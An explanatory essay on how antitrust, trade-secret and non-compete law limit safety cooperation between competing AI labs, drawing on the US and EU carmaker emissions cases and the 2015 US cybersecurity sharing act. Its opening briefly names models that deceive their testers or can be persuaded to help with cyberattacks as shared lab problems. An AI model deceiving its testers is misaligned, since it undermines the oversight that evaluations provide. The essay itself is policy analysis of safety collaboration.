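# Sharing AI safety practices between competing firms under antitrust, trade-secret and non-compete law

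## The three bodies of law and where safety sharing meets them

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete hard for customers, staff and investment, but they face much the same safety problems, such as models that users can persuade to help with a cyberattack, models that deceive their testers, and models that outsiders may steal. A safety practice is a method, test result, incident lesson or procedure that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. A practice that works at one lab has a fair chance of working at another.

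Three bodies of law affect what these competitors may tell each other. Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, forbids firms from making agreements that restrain competition. Trade-secret law protects valuable knowledge that its owner keeps confidential. The law on non-compete clauses and the confidentiality clauses that usually accompany them determines how far a contract can stop a person from taking knowledge to a rival. Legislators and judges developed all three for ordinary commerce. Most of the disputes involving AI have arisen in the United States.

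### What labs could share, and why they hold back

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the main ways labs could work together on safety. Labs could test one another's models, including by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its vulnerabilities). They could report incidents and near misses so that other labs can avoid the same mistakes. They could exchange alignment methods (ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend) and the metrics they use to judge those methods. They could pool computing power for safety work, build models together for use in tests, or write common technical standards. These measures would mostly add to what labs know. The paper also includes an agreement that would limit what labs make, by pausing development once a model crosses a danger threshold.

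Competing AI firms already share a little safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, but only on publicly released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. That is possible, but unreleased models are also what a lab would least want a rival to examine, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

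Commercial motives for secrecy deserve as much weight as legal ones. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, a study of EU competition law, point out that AI companies compete on responsible development. If so, a lab that shares a good safety method gives up a selling point. An incident report can embarrass the lab that writes it and may show rivals something about how its model works. Secrecy can also be a habit. Hua and Belfield cite OpenAI's account of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, in which the company said it could learn little about other groups' efforts to replicate the model because labs often kept results private until they published.

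Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge in court, but that legal uncertainty discourages it, because a lab under commercial pressure may decide that sharing is not worth facing an investigation. That seems plausible, but a lab that would rather keep quiet for business reasons can also cite antitrust as a respectable reason, and changing the law would not remove its business reasons.

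### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main US antitrust rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that separate firms acted together and that their conduct restrained trade unreasonably.

The first, that the firms acted together, takes little to show. The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over frozen potatoes, collects the precedents. No signed agreement is needed, and one appeals court wrote that a wink and a nod will do. In *Container Corporation*, a 1969 Supreme Court case, the defendants had asked one another for their latest prices when they needed them, and each had usually answered, expecting the same in return. The Court held that this was enough to make a combination. Firms can also be found to have acted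 together if they route the information through an intermediary. On that reading, two labs that regularly answer each other's questions are acting together even without a contract, but a lab that publishes its findings on its own initiative is not.

Whether the conduct is unreasonable depends on which of two tests a court applies. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever the reasons for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, lists price fixing, market division and bid rigging, and notes that the accused may offer no defence or justification. Felstead adds output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output restrictions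 per se, but it declined to do so there because some industries, such as sports leagues, cannot offer their product without joint rules. Felstead also notes that judges may hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. A lab defending a joint safety rule would presumably start with these limits on the per se rule.

Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Justice Department's brief sets out the usual order of proof:

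1. The plaintiff shows a substantial harm to competition. Direct evidence would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality; indirect evidence would be market power plus some reason to expect such effects.
2. The defendant offers a justification that is good for competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that the firms could have had the same benefit by less restrictive means, or that the harm outweighs it.

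The FTC likewise looks at whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve the benefit the firms claim for it. Whether greater safety counts as a benefit to competition is unsettled, and the 2026 lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact bears on that question. Because the frontier market has few firms, a plaintiff would have at least a decent argument for market power.

The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal antitrust cases, the FTC can proceed under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents. Customers and rivals who have been harmed can also sue, and those who win receive three times their losses (treble damages). Most antitrust suits are private, so a favorable statement from the agencies only partly reduces a lab's legal risk. Criminal penalties can reach $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual,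 but prosecutors typically reserve them for intentional and clear violations such as price-fixing.

### Exchanges of information

Rivals can break section 1 by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price or a release date. A firm has more reason to cut its price when it does not know what its competitors will charge. Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for facts about a firm's prices, costs, plans or release dates that would help rivals predict what it will do. Exchanging such facts can be evidence of a hidden price-fixing agreement, or it can itself be a violation under the rule of reason.

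The content of the exchange matters most. The FTC explained in a 2014 post that information about price, cost, output, customers or strategic planning is more likely to raise concern than information about routine matters. Sharing current data or future plans is riskier than sharing historical data, and sharing one company's figures is riskier than sharing combined figures that don't reveal any single company's data. Highly technical information, such as the FTC's example of technical data on cyber threats, is less likely to cause trouble.

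The agencies used to recognise a "safety zone" for exchanges that a third party managed, with data more than three months old from at least five participants, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any statistic. They withdrew it in 2023 in favour of judging case by case, as a law firm's note, McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest* (2026), recounts. In the frozen-potato case, the plaintiffs allege that four producers with about 97 per cent of the market sent weekly sales data to an analytics service, and that each received reports showing its own figures beside those of the other three. The defendants replied that the reports held only aggregated, backward-looking data. The Justice Department argued in its brief that such data can still harm competition and enjoys no presumption of legality. It had also argued, in a 2024 filing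 in an older lawsuit over pork, that exchanges of purely aggregated data can violate the antitrust laws. These are an enforcer's arguments rather than court rulings, but a lab's lawyers will read them with care.

In May 2026 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with Agri Stats, a firm that collected prices, output and costs from meat processors' own accounting systems and sent the processors detailed reports that buyers could not get. The head of the antitrust division called it a red flag when companies treat information as too sensitive for the market but share it with their closest competitors. A handful of labs that exchanged safety findings only among themselves would fit that description. They would have to justify keeping the findings from others, though they would have a better reason than Agri Stats had, since a description of how to break a model's safeguards is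 dangerous in the wrong hands.

An incident report is useful when it is recent, specific to one model and not yet public, but each of those features raises the risk under these factors. Its technical subject lowers the risk, because a description of a test or a failure need not contain a price, a cost or a date.

The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which also applies to American labs if their conduct affects trade in the EU. As Hua and Belfield explain, it prohibits agreements, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" (knowing cooperation short of an agreement) whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is restrictive, as in price-fixing or a cap on output, the European Commission need not prove any effect. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the firms prove that it meets four conditions: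 it brings real gains in efficiency or technical progress, consumers receive a fair share of them, every restriction is indispensable, and the firms do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The UK has kept a nearly identical rule since it left the EU. Hua and Belfield count research and development, including a firm's technology and its results, as strategic information, so the technical character of a safety finding protects labs less under Article 101 than under the approach in the FTC's post. They relied on guidelines on information exchange that the Commission has since replaced.

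### Trade secrets

The federal statute, published on the US government's GovInfo site, defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, includes methods, techniques, processes and code among the things that can qualify, so a method for training a safer model can be a trade secret as readily as a method for training a more capable one.

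Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing another's trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. A lab that tells a rival about its own method does not misappropriate it, because the owner has consented. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a rival may also work the method out independently or by reverse engineering.

That freedom comes with difficulties. The most direct is that sharing a secret can end its legal protection. Once a lab publishes a method, the method is no longer a trade secret, and if the lab gives it to a competitor without a promise of confidentiality, a court may later doubt that the lab took reasonable steps to protect it. The lab also may not own everything it wants to share. Its incident report may contain a customer's confidential data or an outside testing firm's technique, and passing those on requires the consent of the customer or the testing firm.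 Finally, the company owns the secret, so an engineer who describes the method to a friend at another lab, even with good intentions, may be disclosing it without the owner's consent.

A lab that receives a rival's trade secret also takes on legal risk. Suppose it accepts a safety method under a promise to use it only for safety work, and a year later ships a commercial feature that resembles it. Even if the lab developed the feature independently, it would have to defend that account in court, with a record showing that its staff had seen the secret. A cautious general counsel might therefore prefer that staff never see the method. Under the statute, some people can also be liable for using or disclosing a secret after learning that they received it by accident.

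Trade-secret law and competition law favor opposite ways of sharing information. A lab that wants to keep its secret should tell few people, privately and under contract. Hua and Belfield advise labs to make incident reports public where they can, because public information carries the least risk under competition law.

### Non-compete and non-disclosure terms

A non-compete clause is a contract term that bars someone from working for or starting a competitor for a time. A non-disclosure term bars someone from revealing specified information, whoever employs them. Much of what a lab's researchers know about why a technique failed never appears in a report, and it spreads when they change jobs. A non-compete clause keeps them from taking that knowledge to a competitor while the clause is in force. A non-disclosure term lets them move but bars them from sharing the specified information, and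 there can be disputes over whether particular knowledge is a former employer's secret or part of a researcher's general skill.

Such terms bind customers as well as staff. A lab may forbid customers from using its model's outputs to build a competing model, mainly to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies the other's abilities. The same terms apply to a rival's safety team that wants to study the model in bulk, because the team is also a customer.

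A non-disclosure agreement between labs more often helps sharing than hinders it. It lets the owner share a method while keeping it secret, and it can limit the recipient to using the method for safety work, which also makes the exchange easier to defend under competition law. Hua and Belfield recommend such terms for researchers on loan to a rival, though they doubt that any contract can stop all leakage once people share an office.

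### Forms of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct from legal liability if the conduct meets stated conditions. Safe harbours can take several forms, which differ greatly in strength.

An exemption gives the strongest protection because the law does not apply to the exempted conduct. The US cybersecurity sharing law of 2015, for example, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. An affirmative defence protects less because the defendant must prove it, and may have to go through much of a lawsuit before being able to do so. European firms are in a similar position under Article 101(3), where they must show that their agreement meets all four conditions.

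A statute can also reduce liability without removing it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and lets ventures that notify the Justice Department and the FTC limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It also allows a venture that wins its case to recover legal fees. Felstead thinks jointly designed red-teaming and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. The act does not cover market division, restrictions on the distribution of a member's products, or exchanges of cost and price data that the venture does not reasonably require. Felstead therefore doubts that a development pause would qualify, and proposes an amendment.

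The agencies can act without Congress by issuing guidance on what they will and will not challenge. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included a safety zone for firms with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, and another for research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead expects that neither would have helped the leading labs much. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Guidance is a weak form of protection because it can change with the people in office and does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

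Advance clearance is narrower still. A company describes a specific plan, and the agency tells it whether it would expect to object. The Justice Department does this through business reviews, and the FTC's staff through advisory opinions. In one advisory opinion, FTC staff told an association of money-transfer companies that they did not intend to challenge a shared database of agents dismissed for failing to comply with laws or company policies. The staff concluded that the database could make compliance with money-laundering rules more efficient and was unlikely to help anyone coordinate prices. A database of safety failures at AI labs would be fairly similar, but a lab would have to submit its plan to learn whether the agency would object.

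An exemption from one of these bodies of law gives no protection under the other two. A firm with an antitrust exemption, for example, can still be sued for passing on a stolen trade secret.

### How much risk each kind of cooperation carries

Hua and Belfield assess fourteen kinds of cooperation under Article 101, and Felstead assesses a shorter list under US law. Both grade the risks in prose without a numbered ranking, but their judgements are fairly similar.

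| Kind of cooperation | Hua and Belfield, EU law | Felstead, US law |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming a rival's model | Manageable, if the testers share only what the exercise needs | Unlikely to raise serious concern |
| Sharing incident reports | No risk if public; otherwise depends on whether they reveal the direction of a lab's research | Unlikely to raise serious concern |
| Telling rivals about coming releases | Potentially riskier than other exchanges; may restrict competition by its object | Risks softening competition |
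| Agreeing to withhold or pause | May restrict competition by its object; hard to exempt | Considerable risk under the per se rule |

Hua and Belfield most often advise working through an independent body. An arrangement in which only competitors do the checking would be hard to justify as indispensable, because an outside auditor could do the same work while exposing fewer secrets. The auditor must be independent in fact, open to all labs on fair terms, and careful to share sensitive information only in aggregated or anonymised form. An intermediary that only relays information leaves the labs as exposed as before. Hua and Belfield consider figures on computing power more sensitive than other safety data, because computing is a main cost of building a model. They see little difficulty with voluntary technical standards that every firm may help to write and use.

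In Felstead's analysis, whether a pause in development is lawful depends on how the labs come to it. He draws on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which labs stop work on a type of model after one of them fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each lab pauses on its own under public pressure, with no understanding between them, there is little basis for an antitrust challenge. If the labs sign a contract to pause, they risk having it held per se illegal. If each signs separately with the same auditor, and all must stop when one fails, the effect may still be a coordinated restriction, but the labs can argue for the rule of reason because the auditor is independent and the tests are objective. If a statute orders the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

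The two studies differ on incident reports. Felstead has few concerns about sharing them, while Hua and Belfield are more cautious because a recent report may reveal what a lab is building. The difference probably reflects Europe's treatment of research data as strategic more than any disagreement about the facts. All three authors would like safety cooperation to succeed, and their grades are predictions of how a court or regulator would react.

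### Lab A and Lab B

An invented case brings the rules together. Lab A discovers a training method that makes a model less willing to help anyone build a biological weapon. It considers telling Lab B, a direct competitor, four things:

- (a) how the method works;
- (b) what it cost to develop and run;
- (c) when Lab A's next model will ship;
- (d) that both labs should adopt the method before they release anything more.

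The method first raises trade-secret questions. Lab A can share it only if no contractor or partner owns part of it, and must decide whether to publish it or share it under a non-disclosure agreement. Lab B must decide whether it wants its engineers to see it. Competition law also applies because the two firms are exchanging information. In the US, the method's technical content weighs in Lab A's favour, while under Article 101 the method is also research data.

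Competition authorities regard the cost as sensitive, and Lab B does not need to know it to install the method. If the figure reveals what Lab A pays for chips or cloud computing, sharing it may also breach Lab A's promise of confidentiality to the supplier.

The shipping date is a future plan, the kind of information that most helps a rival time its own moves. The owner's consent settles the trade-secret question here, so the remaining questions fall under section 1 and Article 101.

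The proposal that both labs adopt the method before any release raises a different issue from the other three because it involves a commitment. If Lab B accepts, the labs have an agreement about the conditions on which they will supply their products. A plaintiff would call this an output restriction, and the labs would defend it as a safety standard. If each lab had independently decided to hold back its own model until the method was in place, there would be no agreement to attack.

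Who sends the message matters for all four. If a researcher at Lab A sends it without asking permission, the company has not consented, and the researcher's duties of secrecy become an issue before the antitrust questions do.

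## Carmakers and exhaust controls: the US case of 1969 and the EU case of 2021

Competition authorities have twice acted against carmakers over joint work on cleaner exhaust, in the United States in 1969 and in the European Union in 2021. Exhaust controls, like AI safety practices, cost the firm money, and much of the benefit goes to people who did not buy the product. A firm that does more than the law requires may gain little from it, so rivals have a motive to agree that none of them will do more.

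### The American patent pool

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars. The manufacturers responded jointly, through a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they signed an agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution-control devices without paying royalties. Engineers from the member companies met in panels and exchanged technical papers.

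An appendix to the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists many of those papers. The panel on engine and vehicle changes alone received eighty papers between October 1967 and June 1969. Toyota described a catalytic converter, Ford described a ceramic reactor for the exhaust manifold, and several firms compared ways of setting idle speed. Most of this looks like the exchange of methods that people now want from AI labs. But on 17 December 1968 five manufacturers each presented emission controls for their 1970 models, which were not yet on sale. Anyone present could see how much the other firms planned to control emissions, and could plan to do no more than they did.

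The Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) in January 1969. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the government charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders. The government alleged that the conspiracy began in 1953, according to Pop History Dig, a history website.

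One allegation was that the companies had agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier. The department alleged that they met the earlier date only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices. Time magazine named two such firms, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and reported that the carmakers rejected those firms' systems and adopted two of their own.

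A pool like this could slow progress even if nobody promised to delay anything. When members share every invention for free, the inventor gets no lead over its rivals and has less reason to spend heavily on research. The department also accused the companies of using the agreement to hold down what they paid for outsiders' patents. A most-favoured-purchaser term can do this because it lets a carmaker buy a patent only if the others can have it on equally good terms. An outside inventor then cannot sell one company an advantage over the rest.

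Nobody established in court how much delay the pool caused, if any. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment. The civil case ended in a consent decree, a settlement approved by a judge, and the companies admitted nothing. States, cities and private plaintiffs wanted an admission of liability that they could use in their own suits for treble damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. Chrysler had protested in 1969 that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. In a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that their claim did not involve proof of any specific delay, according to a 1973 ruling. The 1969 case is therefore good evidence of what enforcers will attack, but much weaker evidence that pooling research made cars dirtier.

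### The decree and its revision

The 1969 decree barred the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and it also barred some conduct that need not involve delay. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1982) summarises two of these bans: the companies could not share confidential information about their emission-control technology, and they could not conspire to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. On a plain reading, the first ban would have stopped a Ford engineer from telling a counterpart at General Motors, in confidence, why a catalyst kept failing.

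By 1981 the Justice Department was willing to let the decree's restrictions lapse. The court approved this, then withdrew its approval because the department and the companies had not followed the statutory procedure. In November 1982 the court replaced the decree with a narrower one that would last five years.

The new version distinguished more carefully between joint research and agreements to delay. The companies could carry out lawful joint research and development, but could not agree to delay a device or to restrict when any member installed it. If they agreed to limit publicity about their research, or to value an outsider's patent together, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. They could file a joint statement with a regulator, but could not agree to refrain from filing individual ones. They also had to license patents from the old pool for free to anyone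 who asked.

### The AdBlue case

The European case also grew out of engineers' meetings. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The system injects a urea solution, known as AdBlue, from a refillable tank. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more of the solution, so the car needs either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which takes up space and adds weight. Carmakers could have competed on how clean the exhaust was, or on how far a customer could drive between refills.

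The European Commission found that the carmakers had agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and refill ranges, and had reached a common understanding of a car's average AdBlue consumption. They had also exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points. This meant each could be fairly sure that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, as saying that the companies "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required". The case was separate from the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used software to cheat official emissions tests.

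The Commission classed the conduct as a restriction by object, which needs no proof of effect. Article 101 expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, but Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) noted that this was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for such an agreement. The Commission reduced the fines because the case was novel, by 20 per cent according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

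The fines still came to €875 million, with €502 million for the Volkswagen group and roughly €373 million for BMW (La Prensa Latina, *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel; the Commission said it would otherwise have owed about €727 million. All the companies acknowledged their part and settled, so the Commission never had to defend its reasoning against a full challenge. Immunity like Daimler's should worry any lab in a legally doubtful arrangement, because it gives each participant a strong financial reason to report the others first.

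The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation raised no competition concerns, such as standardising the AdBlue tank's filler neck, discussing quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly developing a software platform for dosing it. The dosing software is the most interesting of these for AI because it was part of the cleaning system. Presumably the companies could build it together because each remained free to decide how thoroughly to use it to clean exhaust.

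### When a shared minimum becomes a ceiling

Both cases point to a distinction between sharing how to do better and agreeing not to do better. A lab may, at least in principle, explain to a rival how it trained a model to resist a certain attack, but two labs may not agree to stop improving their defences at a certain level. The AdBlue case also shows that sharing plans can have much the same effect as a promise. Rivals who learn how a lab tests a model can test better, but if the lab tells them that its next model will get only two weeks of testing, they learn mainly that they need not do more.

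A common minimum safety standard is harder to classify. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks without a competitive "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Suppose two labs agree that neither will release a model until outside testers have spent four weeks trying to make it help with a cyberattack. A lab that used to allow one week now has to allow four, which is a real gain if it was testing too little.

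But suppose the other lab used to allow eight weeks. It can now cut its testing to four and tell customers that it meets the industry standard, with less fear of losing business to a rival that tests for longer. The two models together then get eight weeks of testing, down from nine, even though both now meet the minimum and nobody proposed a ceiling. The minimum may also be hard to raise later if both labs must agree to a change, because the less cautious one can veto it.

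How likely this is depends on why the careful lab was testing for eight weeks. A shared minimum gives it little reason to stop if it feared a disaster, but weakens its motive if it wanted to look safer than its rival. Labs can reduce the danger by stating in the agreement that anyone may exceed the minimum, publishing their individual results so that customers can see who does, and keeping their future testing plans to themselves. Having an independent body set and revise the minimum would also help.

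The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If labs reached an understanding that none would exceed this legal minimum, it would look very much like the carmakers' agreement.

The distinction is less helpful when labs agree to hold back capabilities for the sake of safety. The carmakers limited technology that would have protected the public, whereas these labs would be slowing the development of powerful models to reduce the harm they might do. Article 101 makes no exception for dangerous technology, so the 2021 decision would probably count against the labs despite this difference. They would then need to show that they met the four conditions for an exemption. The American lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact raises a similar difficulty under US law. Even the four-week testing rule is somewhat open to this objection,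 since it can delay a release.

### The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines

In its current Horizontal Guidelines, which date from 2023, the Commission explains how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the best available indication of what the Commission would investigate.

The European Commission will generally treat certain exchanges of information between competitors as restrictions by object. These include exchanges about prices, production capacity, commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The carmakers' discussions fell largely into the last category. The planned safety level of an unreleased AI model could too, if customers choose between models partly on safety. An account of a past failure and how the lab fixed it fits much less well.

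If a company receives sensitive information from a competitor and remains active in the market, the Commission also presumes that it took the information into account in its decisions. A single meeting can be enough, even if the recipient disclosed nothing in return. Companies usually rebut the presumption by objecting clearly at the time or reporting the exchange to the authorities. A lab whose engineer hears a rival's release date at a safety workshop should therefore object on the spot and keep a record of the objection.

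Companies can lower the risk by using a "clean team", a small group that handles the data and takes no part in commercial decisions. Clean teams suit mergers better than safety work, because the people who could make most use of an incident report are often the engineers building the next model, and they are close to the commercial decisions that a clean team must stay out of.

Under the guidelines, an agreement on technical standards normally falls outside Article 101 if all competitors can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A shared test format or a common way of describing incidents could meet these conditions, but a binding safety minimum could not, because labs would have to comply with it.

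The Commission's chapter on sustainability agreements, new in 2023, is more promising. It allows competitors to bind themselves to a common minimum standard if, among other conditions, they remain free to exceed it. They must also avoid unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information and let others adopt the standard later. The standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is no more than 20 per cent. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*, a law firm's note on the 2021 decision, adds that a sustainability agreement must not be a cover for a cartel.

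Labs could argue that AI safety counts as sustainability, but they could not be sure of succeeding. The Commission's list of examples is open-ended and includes reducing pollution and upholding human rights.

A separate regulation, also from 2023, covers joint research. It exempts qualifying agreements between competitors whose combined market share does not exceed 25 per cent. The leading labs together would probably exceed that on most definitions of their market. This would not make their agreement automatically unlawful, but they would have to assess its legality themselves and bear the risk of being wrong. To qualify for the exemption, all partners must have access to the results. They lose it if they bar one another from independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint project is over. Labs could meet these terms if they agreed to share a method for monitoring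 models, but not if they agreed that nobody would try to improve on it afterwards.

Labs with a novel plan can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. In 2025 it issued one on a plan by port terminal operators to buy electric equipment jointly. Asking for a letter is probably the best route for a European safety standard whose legality is unclear, though the labs would have to describe the plan in detail and the Commission could decline to answer.

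### What EU officials said in 2026

The most senior official to encourage cooperation on AI safety was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who is not a competition enforcer. She told the European Parliament on 16 September 2026 that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how to support industry efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The phrase came from an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published four days earlier. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had urged competing labs to slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, and had called for an American antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. Von der Leyen named no labs and gave no date for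 the meeting.

Labs should not treat her invitation as legal protection. The Commission's fining policy allows it to reduce a fine if a public authority encouraged the conduct, but encouragement alone does not make the conduct lawful.

Competition officials put more weight on rivalry. Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, spoke about AI in New York the day after von der Leyen's speech. In an extract published by the European Commission (2026), she said that a key focus of enforcement had been stopping big technology firms from using their past dominance to gain ground in AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that Europe's top antitrust enforcer had also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In the same report, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding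 whether they were a problem.

The AdBlue case supports the view that competition can reduce risk, because the carmakers held back on cleaning exhaust once they no longer had to compete on it. But competition encourages safety only where customers can see the difference and care about it, and customers have little way of telling which of two AI models would be harder for a terrorist to misuse.

Anthony Whelan, who heads the Commission's competition department, said more generally that political goals such as economic security and innovation could inform competition policy to the extent that consumers and customers benefited (Hirst, 2026, *Resilience, innovation benefits must flow to consumers, says EU's Whelan*). That leaves some room for safety agreements. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, worried that such goals could threaten the main task of keeping competition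 free. Neither was speaking about AI safety, but labs seeking an exemption under Article 101(3) would also have to show a benefit to consumers.

AI labs may find it easier than makers of diesel cars did to show that an agreement benefits their own customers. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, benefits to wider society can count if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market concerned. People who breathe a city's air may never buy a diesel car, but a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would probably harm many of the labs' own customers. The labs could therefore argue that the people paying for a safety agreement were among those it protected.

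## The US cybersecurity sharing law of 2015

In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they warned one another about cyberattacks. The act is the closest American precedent for protecting safety exchanges between AI labs, and the AI security bill now before Congress takes a similar approach. Before the 2015 act, the government had tried telling companies that such warnings carried little antitrust risk.

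### The 2014 policy statement

Companies in the same industry often face the same attackers, so a bank that has blocked an intrusion can help its rivals by telling them how the attack worked. Some companies were already sharing such information before 2014, partly through bodies that individual industries had set up to exchange warnings, but others held back. The main evidence about their reasons is the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued in April 2014. The agencies wrote that some firms might be hesitating because advisers had "counseled" them that sharing information with competitors could raise antitrust concerns. They did not estimate how many firms had received such advice or how much sharing it had prevented.

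The agencies said they would normally judge these exchanges under the rule of reason. They would consider the purpose of the exchange, which was nearly always to protect networks, and the information shared. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malware. A rival can use it to block the malware but not to predict prices. The agencies thought such exchanges highly unlikely to reduce competition.

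The Justice Department had reviewed only one cybersecurity exchange before. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body, asked about a plan for energy companies to exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later details of attacks as they happened. The department raised no objection, relying on the institute's promise that participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. AI labs would find it hard to promise not to discuss future products, because a lab most needs advice about a flaw before it releases the model, when discussing the flaw means discussing a future product.

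Bill Baer, then head of the antitrust division at the Department of Justice (DOJ), called properly designed sharing of threat information an "antitrust no-brainer", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC (Federal Trade Commission) Opine* (2014). Companies still wanted a law. The law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the agencies' statement did not offer liability protection or a safe harbour, which were a main reason companies had supported some of the proposed legislation. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The agencies also called their analysis "intensely fact-driven" and warned that companies using an exchange as a cover for price-fixing could face antitrust trouble. A cautious lawyer could therefore still insist on reviewing each exchange, which would slow sharing during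 an attack.

### What the Act lets companies share

In April 2015, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended a bill in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), and President Obama signed the final version that December. The law also addressed concerns other than antitrust. *President Obama Signs Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to Encourage Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a note by the law firm Cadwalader, explained that companies feared that the public could obtain their reports through records requests, that the data might identify individuals, and that regulators might use the information as evidence against them.

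The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attack or a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Examples are signs that someone is probing a network, a method of getting past a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, and the harm an attack has done. A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system.

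Both definitions depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a threat is generally an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system. The Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

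### The protections and their limits

Under the antitrust exemption in the federal code on GovInfo, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption also covers helping one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack, so one company could lend another its engineers.

The Act does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up or monopolise a market, organise boycotts, or exchange price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition. A lab could tell a rival how hackers got into its servers, but if it added that the break-in had delayed its next release by a month, the Act would probably not protect that part of the message.

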